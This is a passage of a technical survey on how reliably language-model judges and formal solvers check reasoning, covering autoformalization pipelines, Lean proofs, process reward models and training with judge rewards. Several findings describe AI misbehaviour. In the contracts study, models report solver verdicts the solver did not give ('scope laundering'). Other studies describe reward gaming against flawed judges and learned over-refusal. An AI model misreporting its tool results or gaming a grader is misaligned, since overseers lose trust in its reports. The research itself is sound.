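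Models have trouble fixing their errors as well as noticing them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a study of four open models that don't use long reasoning, concludes that their main failure is in monitoring their own work as they write. Inserting an expression of uncertainty steered them away from wrong paths. But even when they were told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

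The phrase "bias in self-correction" should therefore refer only to a model correcting an error less often in its own reply than the same error in someone else's text. Tsui's experiment shows this bias in models that answer without long reasoning, but largely doesn't find it in models that reason at length. Reasoning models still miss some errors wherever they appear, but that is a lack of skill rather than bias. A fall in accuracy after revision doesn't prove bias either, because it can result from high starting accuracy or from a prompt that makes the model too ready to change its answers.

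The bias also has limited relevance to the LogicGraph criticism. A judge normally receives another model's reasoning in the user's message, where models corrected errors most reliably. If the judge still accepts an invalid step there, a bias against correcting its own replies cannot be the cause.

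## Can translation into formal logic replace the judge's opinion?

In LogicGraph's pipeline, a language model only translates each step into formal logic, and a solver (a program that applies fixed rules of logic) checks whether the step follows. The pipeline agreed with human annotators on almost 99% of steps, but the reasoning problems it checked began as formulas, unlike ordinary arguments. Translating an ordinary argument requires deciding what its sentences mean and which unstated premises to allow, and in most current systems a language model makes those decisions.

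### One argument, step by step

Here is an argument about visitors to a laboratory: "You may enter only if you have a badge. Everyone on the tour may enter. Ben has no badge. So Ben may not enter. So he is not on the tour."

The pipeline first separates the three premises from the two steps and lists what each step uses. The first step uses the badge rule and the fact about Ben. The second uses the tour rule and the conclusion of the first. The model then translates everything into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if ... then" (→) and "for every" (∀). With $E(x)$ for "x may enter", $B(x)$ for "x has a badge" and $T(x)$ for "x is on the tour", the premises are

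$$\forall x\,(E(x) \to B(x)), \qquad \forall x\,(T(x) \to E(x)), \qquad \neg B(\text{Ben}).$$

To test a step, the solver assumes that the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and looks for a contradiction. For premises $p$ and conclusion $q$,

$$q \text{ follows from } p \iff p \land \neg q \text{ cannot be true}.$$

In the first step, the negated conclusion is $E(\text{Ben})$. The badge rule then gives $B(\text{Ben})$, which contradicts the third premise, so the step follows. In the second step, the negated conclusion is $T(\text{Ben})$. The tour rule then gives $E(\text{Ben})$, which contradicts the first step's conclusion.

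Suppose someone adds, "Ana has a badge, so she may enter." The premises are the badge rule and $B(\text{Ana})$, and the negated conclusion is $\neg E(\text{Ana})$. These can all be true together, because Ana could have a badge and still be barred for another reason. The solver reports that the step does not follow and can return this situation as a counterexample.

The third possible result is no decision. As *FOL-Traces* (2025) notes, a program can confirm any valid formula of first-order logic but cannot always disprove an invalid one, so it may run out of time. This seems to be rare in practice. In *FoVer*, Pei, Du and Jin (2025) report that the solver Z3 failed to decide about 1% of cases.

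A careful pipeline also checks whether the premises are consistent on their own. The solver certifies a conclusion by finding a contradiction between the premises and the conclusion's negation, so if the premises already contradict each other, it will certify any conclusion.

### One reversed rule

"You may enter only if you have a badge" means that entry implies a badge. A hasty translator may write the rule the other way round, so that a badge implies entry. That changes both verdicts:

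| Badge rule as translated | "Ana has a badge, so she may enter" | "Ben has no badge, so he may not enter" |
|---|---|---|
| $E(x) \to B(x)$ (right) | does not follow | follows |
| $B(x) \to E(x)$ (reversed) | follows | does not follow |

The solver makes no mistake in either row, but its guarantee covers only the formulas, not the sentences they translate. Nothing in the second run looks wrong, because the formulas are grammatical and the premises are consistent.

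*Divide and Translate* (2024) offers a way to catch such errors. When a model produces two candidate formulas for a sentence, a solver finds a situation in which one is true and the other false, and the model then judges whether the sentence is true in that situation. For the badge rule, the situation could be that Ana has a badge but may not enter. The rule allows this, so the reversed formula must be wrong. A concrete case is easier to judge than a pair of formulas, but the answer is still a model's opinion, and the method needs at least one correct candidate.

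Another check is to translate in both directions. *QMFOL* (2026) generates test problems as formulas, has a model turn them into English and back into logic, and keeps a problem only if a theorem prover still gives the known verdict. This check can miss translation errors, because a formula with the wrong meaning can still lead to the right verdict. It also keeps only sentences that models translate well, so a pipeline will probably score higher on these problems than on ordinary text.

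### FoVer: how many translations run, and how many are right

In FoVer, a language model writes a short Python program that lists the claims in a text, definitions of its terms, any common knowledge the argument needs, and the conclusion. The Z3 solver then tests both the conclusion and its negation. The pipeline reports an error if the claims contradict each other or if the model has included the conclusion among the definitions or the common knowledge, which never happened in the tests.

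Pei and colleagues tested it on three kinds of material. ProofWriter consists of small sets of invented facts and rules, and FOLIO has more natural premises written by people. REVEAL contains reasoning that language models wrote for four sets of questions, with human labels for whether it is logically correct. The researchers took samples from two of the sets, MuSiQue and StrategyQA. These are the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the translator, in per cent:

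| Material | Translations that ran | Right verdicts among those | Right verdicts overall | Same model, no solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 92.5 | 98.4 | 91.0 | 54.5 |
| FOLIO | 93.6 | 81.1 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| REVEAL, MuSiQue | 92.5 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 64.2 |
| REVEAL, StrategyQA | 82.5 | 82.8 | 68.3 | 75.8 |

The overall figure counts a program that did not run as a wrong verdict. The pipeline was nearly perfect on invented rules, but on reasoning written by models, it helped with MuSiQue questions and not with StrategyQA questions. With GPT-4o as the translator, the loss on StrategyQA was larger (59.2% against 79.2%). Pei and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets to language. MuSiQue questions ask for specific facts, while StrategyQA reasoning contains phrases like "longer than every number discovered in Pi", which can be read in several ways.

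The improvement among the programs that ran came from accepting more valid reasoning. Without the solver, the models often rejected valid conclusions because they were too cautious or because they confused logical correctness with factual truth, the same error that models made with valid syllogisms whose conclusions were false. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a solver catches invalid steps that a judge would accept.

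FoVer does not check the translation itself. It only requires that the program run, that its premises be consistent, and that the final verdict match the human label. On ProofWriter, some of the mismatches came from wrong labels. Pei and colleagues examined a few questions that FoVer had answered but the test labeled "unknown", and found that FoVer was right. They then report 100% accuracy on the programs that ran, but this score counts every definite answer to an "unknown" question as correct, which would include any false acceptance.

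### VeriCoT: writing the missing premises down

Most arguments leave premises out, and a solver that receives only the stated premises will reject nearly all of these arguments. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) measured this by switching off the part of their system that supplies missing premises. Only 3.3% of reasoning traces for ProofWriter then passed, as did 2.9% for biomedical questions and 0.6% for tax law questions.

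The full system checks a trace one step at a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step, and Z3 checks it against everything established so far. If the step neither follows from nor contradicts what came before, the model looks for premises in the source text or in common sense that would support it. Z3 then checks that these premises are consistent with what came before and that the step follows from them. A step fails if the model can't translate it, if it contradicts something established, or if no suitable premise supports it.

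In the paper's example, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005 and living with his father Bob, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The trace states that he is at most 18. That doesn't follow from his birth year until the system adds a common-sense premise:

$$\forall x, y \;\; \text{age}(x, y) \le y - \text{birthYear}(x).$$

The trace then states that children aged 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify. This follows from the source document's broader rule, which covers everyone under 21.

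The same example shows how easy it is to misread a formula. The paper says that a step claiming Charlie is at most 15 would contradict the added premise, but that premise sets only an upper limit, and a 15-year-old is below it. To find a contradiction, the system would also need a lower limit, that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. With the premises as written, the solver would find only that the step does not follow.

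Like a gap-filling judge, VeriCoT supplies missing premises, but it writes them down so that a reader can reject them. However, there is always some premise that would make an invalid step valid. "Everyone with a badge may enter" is consistent with the rest of the laboratory argument, and adding it makes Ana's step valid. VeriCoT can catch such a step only if the premise is recognized as unjustified, and it relies on a language model to judge that. The model rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the material, and 77% to 81% of them necessary. Since these are the model's own ratings, they don't show how often it approves a bad premise.

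Feng, Weir and colleagues call their main result "precision", but it is the share of passed traces with a right final answer, not the share with valid steps. Comparing it with the share of right answers among the failed traces, calculated from the published figures, shows how much a pass adds (all in per cent):

| Material | Traces that passed | Right answers among passed | Right answers among failed |
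|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 61 |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3 | 84.3 | 80 |
| Tax law | 15.2 | 87.0 | 79 |

A pass is a strong sign that the answer is right when the question uses invented rules. On the biomedical questions, answers that pass are hardly more likely to be right than those that don't, and three quarters of the traces don't pass. Traces failed most often because the system could not supply a missing premise, rather than because it couldn't translate a step.

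When the model was given the reason a trace had failed and revised it, the pass rate rose by about 12 points on average. Final-answer accuracy changed by about two points at most, and sometimes fell. Revision mostly made the traces easier to verify.

### NL2FOL: fallacies in news and quizzes

*Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents NL2FOL, a pipeline for detecting fallacies. It splits a text into a claim and what supposedly follows from it, picks out the things and properties mentioned, and adds background relations between them, such as that loving cheese implies liking it. A solver then tests whether the resulting formula is valid. If it isn't, a language model translates the solver's counterexample into plain English.

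They tested it on fallacies from quiz websites and from climate news, each mixed with an equal number of sound inferences about everyday scenes. The table compares GPT-4o inside the pipeline with GPT-4o judging directly. The percentages are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Material | Fallacies passed, direct | Fallacies passed, pipeline | Sound inferences rejected, direct | Sound inferences rejected, pipeline |
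|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz websites | 4 | 18 | 4 | 26 |
| Climate news | 58 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

On climate news, the pipeline passed far fewer fallacies than the direct judge but rejected ten times as many sound inferences. On the quiz examples, it did worse on both. Lalwani and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the quiz examples and their labels in training, which would inflate the direct judge's scores. The climate comparison has a weakness too, because the fallacies come from news articles and the sound inferences are about skateboards and dogs, so the two groups differ in much more than their logic.

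The pipeline's accuracy depends mostly on the background relations. Without them, it rejected about 80% of the sound inferences, which left its accuracy close to chance. One inference it wrongly rejected was "Two dogs are fighting in a field. Consequently, the two dogs are outside," because it had failed to add that anything in a field is outside.

Lalwani and colleagues don't report what share of texts the pipeline could translate overall. When they asked larger models to write the whole formula in one go, more than 95% of the outputs had syntax errors, so they broke the translation into steps. In most cases, o1-preview failed to complete even the step-by-step version.

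Logic experts reviewed 100 of the pipeline's wrong verdicts. Missing or wrong background knowledge accounted for 54, a bad split into claim and conclusion for 19, and misidentified properties for 13. Only 13 came from writing the formula itself, and one was a wrong label. But a review of wrong verdicts cannot find bad translations that led to right ones, and the paper's own examples include one. The text concludes that a person is playing baseball outdoors. In the formula, someone is playing baseball and something is outdoors, but the two need not be the same:

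$$\exists c\, \exists a\, \big(\text{PlayingBaseball}(a) \land \text{Outdoors}(c)\big).$$

The solver called the inference valid, which is the expected verdict, so the example counts as a success.

A mistranslation can also hide a fallacy. "Everyone is doing the Low-Carb Diet" is an appeal to popularity with the unstated conclusion that you should do it too. The pipeline translated it as "if someone is doing something, then someone is doing something". That formula is always true, so the pipeline missed the fallacy.

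### Contracts: fewer false acceptances, more false rejections

Legal text is a harder test, because its sentences are long and lawyers rely on a lot of shared background to read them. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) took clauses from real confidentiality agreements, each paired with a claim about it. Earlier annotators had labeled whether the clause supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers relabeled several hundred pairs under the solver's strict definition. Of the 109 labels that changed, 89 became "neutral", meaning that the claim neither follows from the clause nor contradicts it.

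One clause, for example, limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it. The claim to be checked is that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though most readers would accept the claim anyway. People found these cases difficult too. The annotators agreed on 81% of the pairs, and their disagreements were mostly about whether a claim was supported or neutral.

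Five models then classified the pairs directly and also translated them for Z3 to classify. The table shows the two most common errors and the share of translations that produced no usable program, all as percentages of the test.

| Model | Neutral called supported, direct | Same, by solver | Supported called neutral, direct | Same, by solver | Unusable program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0 |
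| gpt-oss-120b | 17.4 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 18.1 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.4 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 27.3 | 28.7 |

This is better evidence than FoVer's that a solver reduces false acceptance, since the error fell by at least half for every model. For the weaker translators, part of the drop came from programs that gave no verdict, but Claude had none of those. But the solver missed more conclusions that do follow, usually because the translation had left out something they need. The remaining false acceptances occurred because the translators sometimes added rules that the contract doesn't contain, such as an obligation that continues after the agreement ends.

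Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues also had each model classify the pairs from its own formulas, with instructions to run the solver. Some models reported "supported" or "contradicted" when running the program gave "neutral". The paper calls this "scope laundering". It occurred in 15.3% of cases for gpt-oss-120b and 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% when unusable programs are excluded). A model's mention of a solver is therefore not evidence that the solver produced the verdict. The safe procedure is to run the program outside the model and take the verdict from the program's output.

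Even so, for all five models, these unfaithful verdicts matched the labels more often than the solver's did. With Claude, the model was right on 83.0% of pairs and the solver on 74.5%. A model that overlooks a gap in the formulas may be making up for a poor translation, since it has also seen the sentences. The size of the difference for Claude is doubtful, though, because the published solver errors add up to only about 12% of the pairs, while an accuracy of 74.5% implies more than 25%.

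The researchers propose having a lawyer, rather than the model, settle such cases. When the solver returns "neutral", it can also find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict. The lawyer would then decide whether to accept those assumptions, without having to list all the relevant background in advance.

### When plain reasoning does as well

Solvers have become less useful on short problems as models have improved. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) compared strong 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without a solver. Each had one attempt, and an invalid formula counted as a random guess. On three standard tests, including ProofWriter, the solver typically added less than one percentage point. Much of FoVer's large gain on ProofWriter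 therefore reflects how poorly 2024 models did on that test without a solver.

The solver still helped with long chains of reasoning. On artificial problems that needed 14 to 17 steps, models with a solver kept 76.7% of their accuracy, compared with 62.2% for models without one. Models with a solver were also less affected by irrelevant facts and rules. A model reasoning in words may lose track of a premise from twelve steps earlier, which doesn't happen with a solver.

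The study also found that small models often wrote formulas the solver could not read, while larger models wrote readable formulas and made mostly errors of meaning. The larger models were more accurate, but their errors are harder to notice because the solver can run a readable formula even if it reverses a rule. These tests asked models to solve problems rather than judge someone else's solution, and all the problems had clear wording and definite answers.

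### Arguments that resist translation

A solver for first-order logic tests whether a conclusion must be true if the premises are. In many good arguments, the premises only make the conclusion likely. "Nineteen in twenty patients recover, so Ana will probably recover" is reasonable, but its conclusion could be false even if the premise is true, and first-order logic has no symbol for "probably". One can rewrite the argument as arithmetic about probabilities, but it then needs the further premise that Ana is a typical patient, which people are likely to dispute.

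Causal arguments raise the same difficulty. Lalwani and colleagues give the example of a fallacy that concludes washing a car affects the weather because it rains every time someone washes their car. A solver will reject this, since nothing in the formula connects "happened after" with "caused". But it will also reject the conclusion that a drug works because patients who received it by lottery recovered twice as often as the others. To separate the good argument from the bad one, the translator has to add a premise about when a comparison supports a causal claim, and the solver can't determine whether that premise is right.

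Vague words force the translator to choose a precise meaning that isn't in the text. To test "the hotel is near the station, so you can walk", a translator needs a distance that counts as near and a distance that people can walk, and the verdict depends on those two numbers.

Ambiguous words are a more serious problem, because translation can remove the error the judge is supposed to find. An example is "Every bank lends money. The heron nests on a bank. So the heron nests on something that lends money." If the translator uses one symbol for both kinds of bank, the translated argument is valid. This matters for everyday arguments, since words used in two senses were among the most common faults in SmartyPat-Bench.

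Translation into formal logic can change the meaning of even the word "if". In first-order logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Pei and colleagues found a FOLIO conclusion of this form in which both parts were false. The conclusion was labeled false, but the solver returned "true", and they attributed the mismatch to a labeling error. They are right by the rules of logic, but the person who wrote the label may have read "if" in its everyday sense.

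### What a proof assistant guarantees

Formal checking works best in mathematics, because mathematical terms have exact definitions and large shared libraries already contain many of these definitions in formal language. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in such a language, and Lean is the one used most visibly in recent AI results. A person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small central program checks that every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems or axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Unlike the pipelines above, Lean doesn't have to find the proof or fill its gaps. If a step is missing, the check fails, unless the writer has marked the gap with the word "sorry", which Lean reports.

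Once a formal proof passes the check, nobody needs to read it to know that the theorem follows. People still have to confirm that the formal theorem, including its definitions, matches what they meant, and that the proof doesn't use an extra axiom that assumes the hard part.

Two claims about the P versus NP problem show why translation into formal logic can't fully replace the judge's opinion. The problem asks whether every question whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The entry for *p_ne_np* in Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, describes a "machine-verified proof" that the answer is no, with no gaps and two axioms. *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP* (Arthanari, 2026) claims a machine-verified proof that the answer is yes. Both can't be right, so if Lean accepted both files, at least one must rest on a false axiom or prove something other than what its title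 claims.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is an example of the check done properly. The hypothesis holds that for some fixed $c > 0$, every algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on formulas with $n$ variables. OpenAI released a paper with a faster algorithm and a Lean proof. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time for a formula with $m$ clauses as

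$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. The second exponent divided by $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. So for any $c$, the algorithm eventually takes fewer than $2^{cn}$ steps, as long as the number of clauses isn't exponential, and the hypothesis is false.

Fortnow also points out that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, so someone had to check whether the theorem Lean verified still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider did so a day after the announcement, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. He compared the formal statement with the intended result and found that the statement is correct and its bound is strong enough. He didn't judge the proof itself, and didn't need to, because Lean had checked it.

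Comparing a formal statement with the original claim takes expertise. A formal statement about running time, for example, has to define what an algorithm is and how to count its steps. If a faulty definition let an algorithm solve a formula of any size in one step, the theorem would be trivial to prove and meaningless, but Lean would still accept the proof.

A correct statement can also mean less in practice than its headline suggests. Szeider calculated that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store an input large enough for the faster method to begin. The refutation still holds, because the hypothesis is about what happens as inputs grow without limit. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for related problems such as the Travelling Salesman. Lean's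 certificate shows that a theorem is true without explaining why. For readers who want to understand the argument, Fortnow recommends starting with a simpler proof that Ryan O'Donnell posted afterwards.

Announcements of formal proofs also need to be compared with what was proved. In September 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that anyone can check the proof by machine, but also that the published text claims less than the announcement did. The machine check therefore doesn't cover everything in the announcement.

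Reading a theorem is much less work than reading its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists its twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each. Someone checking the translation can read those instead of 249 pages, but also has to trust or inspect the definitions used in the statements. In mathematics, many of those definitions come from a library that others have already examined. No such library exists for contracts or newspaper columns, so the translator has to make up the definitions for each new argument.

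## Can training, or a better grading procedure, make judges reliable?

Few contracts, essays or ordinary proofs will ever exist in a formal language, so language models will continue to judge them in natural language. Developers try to improve these judges by training them on graded examples or by changing the grading procedure, for instance by combining several verdicts. Some errors remain either way, but statistical methods can partly correct their effect on averages.

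### How a process reward model learns

A process reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced. It gives a score after each step of a solution instead of predicting the next word. Training it requires many solutions with a label on every step. People can supply the labels, but this is expensive, and they often disagree. ProcessBench discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because the annotators disagreed.

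A cheaper method needs only the final answer. A language model takes the solution up to step $t$ and finishes it $K$ times, often eight, and a program compares each final answer $a_k$ with the known answer $a^*$. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual ways of turning the results into a label:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*), \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \max_k \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*).$$

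The soft label is the share of continuations that end in the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them does.

Neither label measures whether a step is valid. Suppose a problem asks whether 97 is prime, and a step reads "97 is odd, so it is prime". The inference is invalid, but the step gets a good label because nearly every continuation will end with the right answer. A valid first step in a very hard problem may get a 0 because the model can't finish the proof. Suppose the hard label uses eight continuations. If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in five, that step passes with probability $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$. If it completes a hard problem from a valid step one time in ten, that step passes with probability $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$.

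*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines a process reward model's score as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the steps so far. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses the term "process reward model" for a model that scores whether each step is correct, so readers have to check which quantity a given model estimates.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. These are its balanced F1 scores on ProcessBench:

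| Source of labels | Training solutions | Grade-school problems | Hardest olympiad set | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Sampled labels worked best on easy problems, where a model that has made no mistake so far will usually finish correctly. On the hardest set, the model trained on them classified only 54% of the correct solutions as correct, compared with 86% for the model trained on human labels. This gap would be expected if many valid steps in hard problems had been labeled invalid.

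A common test of process reward models did not reveal this weakness. When each model chose the best of eight solutions, the one trained on sampled labels did slightly better than the one trained on human labels (65.9% against 64.9% correct answers). This test counts only final answers, so it favors a model that predicts final answers. None of the models beat a majority vote among the eight solutions (66.2%).

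Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the sampled labels and a language-model judge placed the first error at the same step. Training on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. They used this kind of filtering for their released models, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, whose score was so much lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench.

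### Judges that write a critique

Readers can't tell from a number alone what is wrong with a step. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares three kinds of trained judge that answer in words: one gives a verdict on the final answer, one gives a verdict on each step, and one writes a rationale before each step's verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) calls judges that write their verdicts "generative". These judges can spend more computation on a difficult step, and a program can still extract a score from the probability the judge gives to the word "correct".

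Training a judge only on its verdicts leaves its critiques unchecked. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' critiques with human ones on tasks where a judge picks the better of two answers. The rate of right choices with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained for judging. With only two options, a judge can easily be right for a bad reason. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro decided whether each critique matched the human one, and some of the "flawed" critiques may have raised fair points the human had left out.

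### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a judge and a proof-writing model (the prover) together. The researchers collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

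The judge saw only the problem and the proof, with no reference solution. It had to write a critique and then a score $s'$. If the format was right, its reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $s$ is the experts' score. Under this rule, a judge that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if it invents the fault. Experts therefore graded some of the judge's critiques too, and Shao and colleagues used these grades to train a second judge. It checks whether the alleged faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's rating, so inventing a fault became costly even when the score was right.

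The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second judge rated the critiques, and the first judge had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise could reflect what the second judge rates highly rather than better critiques.

The prover's training came next. Early on, the prover tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate judge easily found errors in them. Shao and colleagues had it write a proof and then grade that proof, with the reward

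$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m.$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score for the proof, $s'$ is the prover's own score, and $m$ is the rating of its self-critique. These are the highest rewards the prover can get in six cases, with $m = 1$:

| Judge's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

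The formula gives the prover some reward for admitting that a proof has failed and none for falsely claiming success. But it rewards agreement with the judge, so it rewards truthfulness only when the judge is right. If the judge accepts an invalid proof, the prover gets 1.00 for calling the proof correct and at most 0.76 for admitting that it is invalid.

As the prover improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the judge needed new graded proofs to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the grading. The judge examined each proof many times, and the second judge voted on whether each reported fault was real. If the votes upheld enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If they upheld no faults, the proof got 1. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human grading.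 Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. One weakness is that a proof gets the label 1 if every reading misses its errors, so the next judge learns to accept them.

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then used the critiques to rewrite the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the results. The system solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and 4 of 6 at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for another. On the 2024 Putnam, it solved 11 of 12 problems and scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs of all 20 fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. When the system did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proof.

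These results are good evidence that a trained judge can guide a prover to correct proofs. But they measure the whole system, not how often the judge accepts bad proofs from other writers. DeepSeekMath-V2's win over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own judge did the grading and only DeepSeek's prover had been trained to score well with that judge.

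Speed also matters when a judge supplies rewards, because training requires a great many grades. *QED-Nano* (2026) is a small prover that learned first from DeepSeekMath-V2's outputs and then from grades given by gpt-oss-20b. Its developers chose gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, because it responds quickly, and they had it grade against a marking scheme.

### Labels from formal tools

Formal tools can label steps without experts or sampled continuations. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called FoVer, unrelated to the FoVer of Pei and colleagues, which translates texts for a solver. Kamoi's team had two small models write solutions directly in formal notation, so no translation was needed. Z3 then checked steps in logic problems, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked steps in proofs about grade-school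 word problems. The tools labeled 40,000 steps, half of them as wrong.

A simple example shows what such labels can teach. The premises are $A \to B$, $B \to C$ and $A$. The first step correctly derives $B$. The second derives $C$ but cites the wrong rule:

$$B,\; A \to B \;\nvdash\; C.$$

$C$ follows from the full set of premises but not from the ones the step cites, so Z3 labels the step as wrong. The "Controlled" step that judges passed in LogicGraph had the same kind of fault. Training on these labels could therefore discourage gap-filling, but Kamoi and colleagues didn't measure that directly.

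Training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the labels made them better at judging reasoning in ordinary language. On ProcessBench, the AUROC for telling correct steps from wrong ones rose from 0.674 to 0.773 for Llama and from 0.759 to 0.858 for Qwen. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another when their wording is misleadingly similar. When Llama chose among seven candidate solutions on HANS, training raised its accuracy from 69.2% to 81.2%.

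The gains were smaller for stronger models. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on HANS rose only from 84.4% to 86.0%, and the newer Qwen 3 4B improved by an average of less than a point across five tests. Training on formal labels can also make a judge too strict. After training, Llama's score for a step that rounded 5.444... to 5.44 fell from 1.00 to 0.68, even though the rounding didn't harm the solution.

### What a model learns from a flawed judge

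When a judge's verdict is the reward, training pushes a model towards whatever the judge accepts, so the model's reasoning improves only as far as the judge is right. For example, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that a model trained on step scores can collect reward for long steps with little content. *ExpRL* (2026) reports that judges worked less well as a source of rewards without a reference solution, and often became unreliable when the reference was wrong.

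Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used 814 training runs to measure what a model inherits from its judge. They trained two small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorized it for that one question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But when a judge was wrong about a whole kind of question, the effect did spread. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it could answer before. Training had not erased the answers, since the model got 94% of the capitals right when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I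 don't know".

To confirm the cause, the researchers used a grader about as lenient as the answer key and changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers. The refusal rate for former capitals rose from 5% to 90%. The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or the overall refusal rate. Graders' preferences about form also spread. When a grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

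As a defence, Yue and Vance removed the judge. They sampled many answers from the untrained model, then rewarded it for giving the most common one, or for saying "I don't know" where the samples disagreed. On new questions, this came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key, on a 100-point scale, and the models kept about nine in ten of the former capitals they knew. The method can't correct an error that most of the samples share, and it doesn't suit proofs, which have no short answer to vote on. It is reasonable to expect a judge that misses one kind of logical gap to teach a prover to leave such gaps, but these experiments concern factual recall and don't test this.

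### Reasoning before the verdict

The simplest change to the grading procedure is to let the judge reason before it answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three small Qwen 3 models, which can work with or without a reasoning phase. The models picked the better of two answers in RewardBench, a test set with sections on chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives averages over the four sections for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

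| Procedure | Accuracy (%) | Computation, relative to a plain verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Written grading criteria | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning first | 89.7 | 1.8 |

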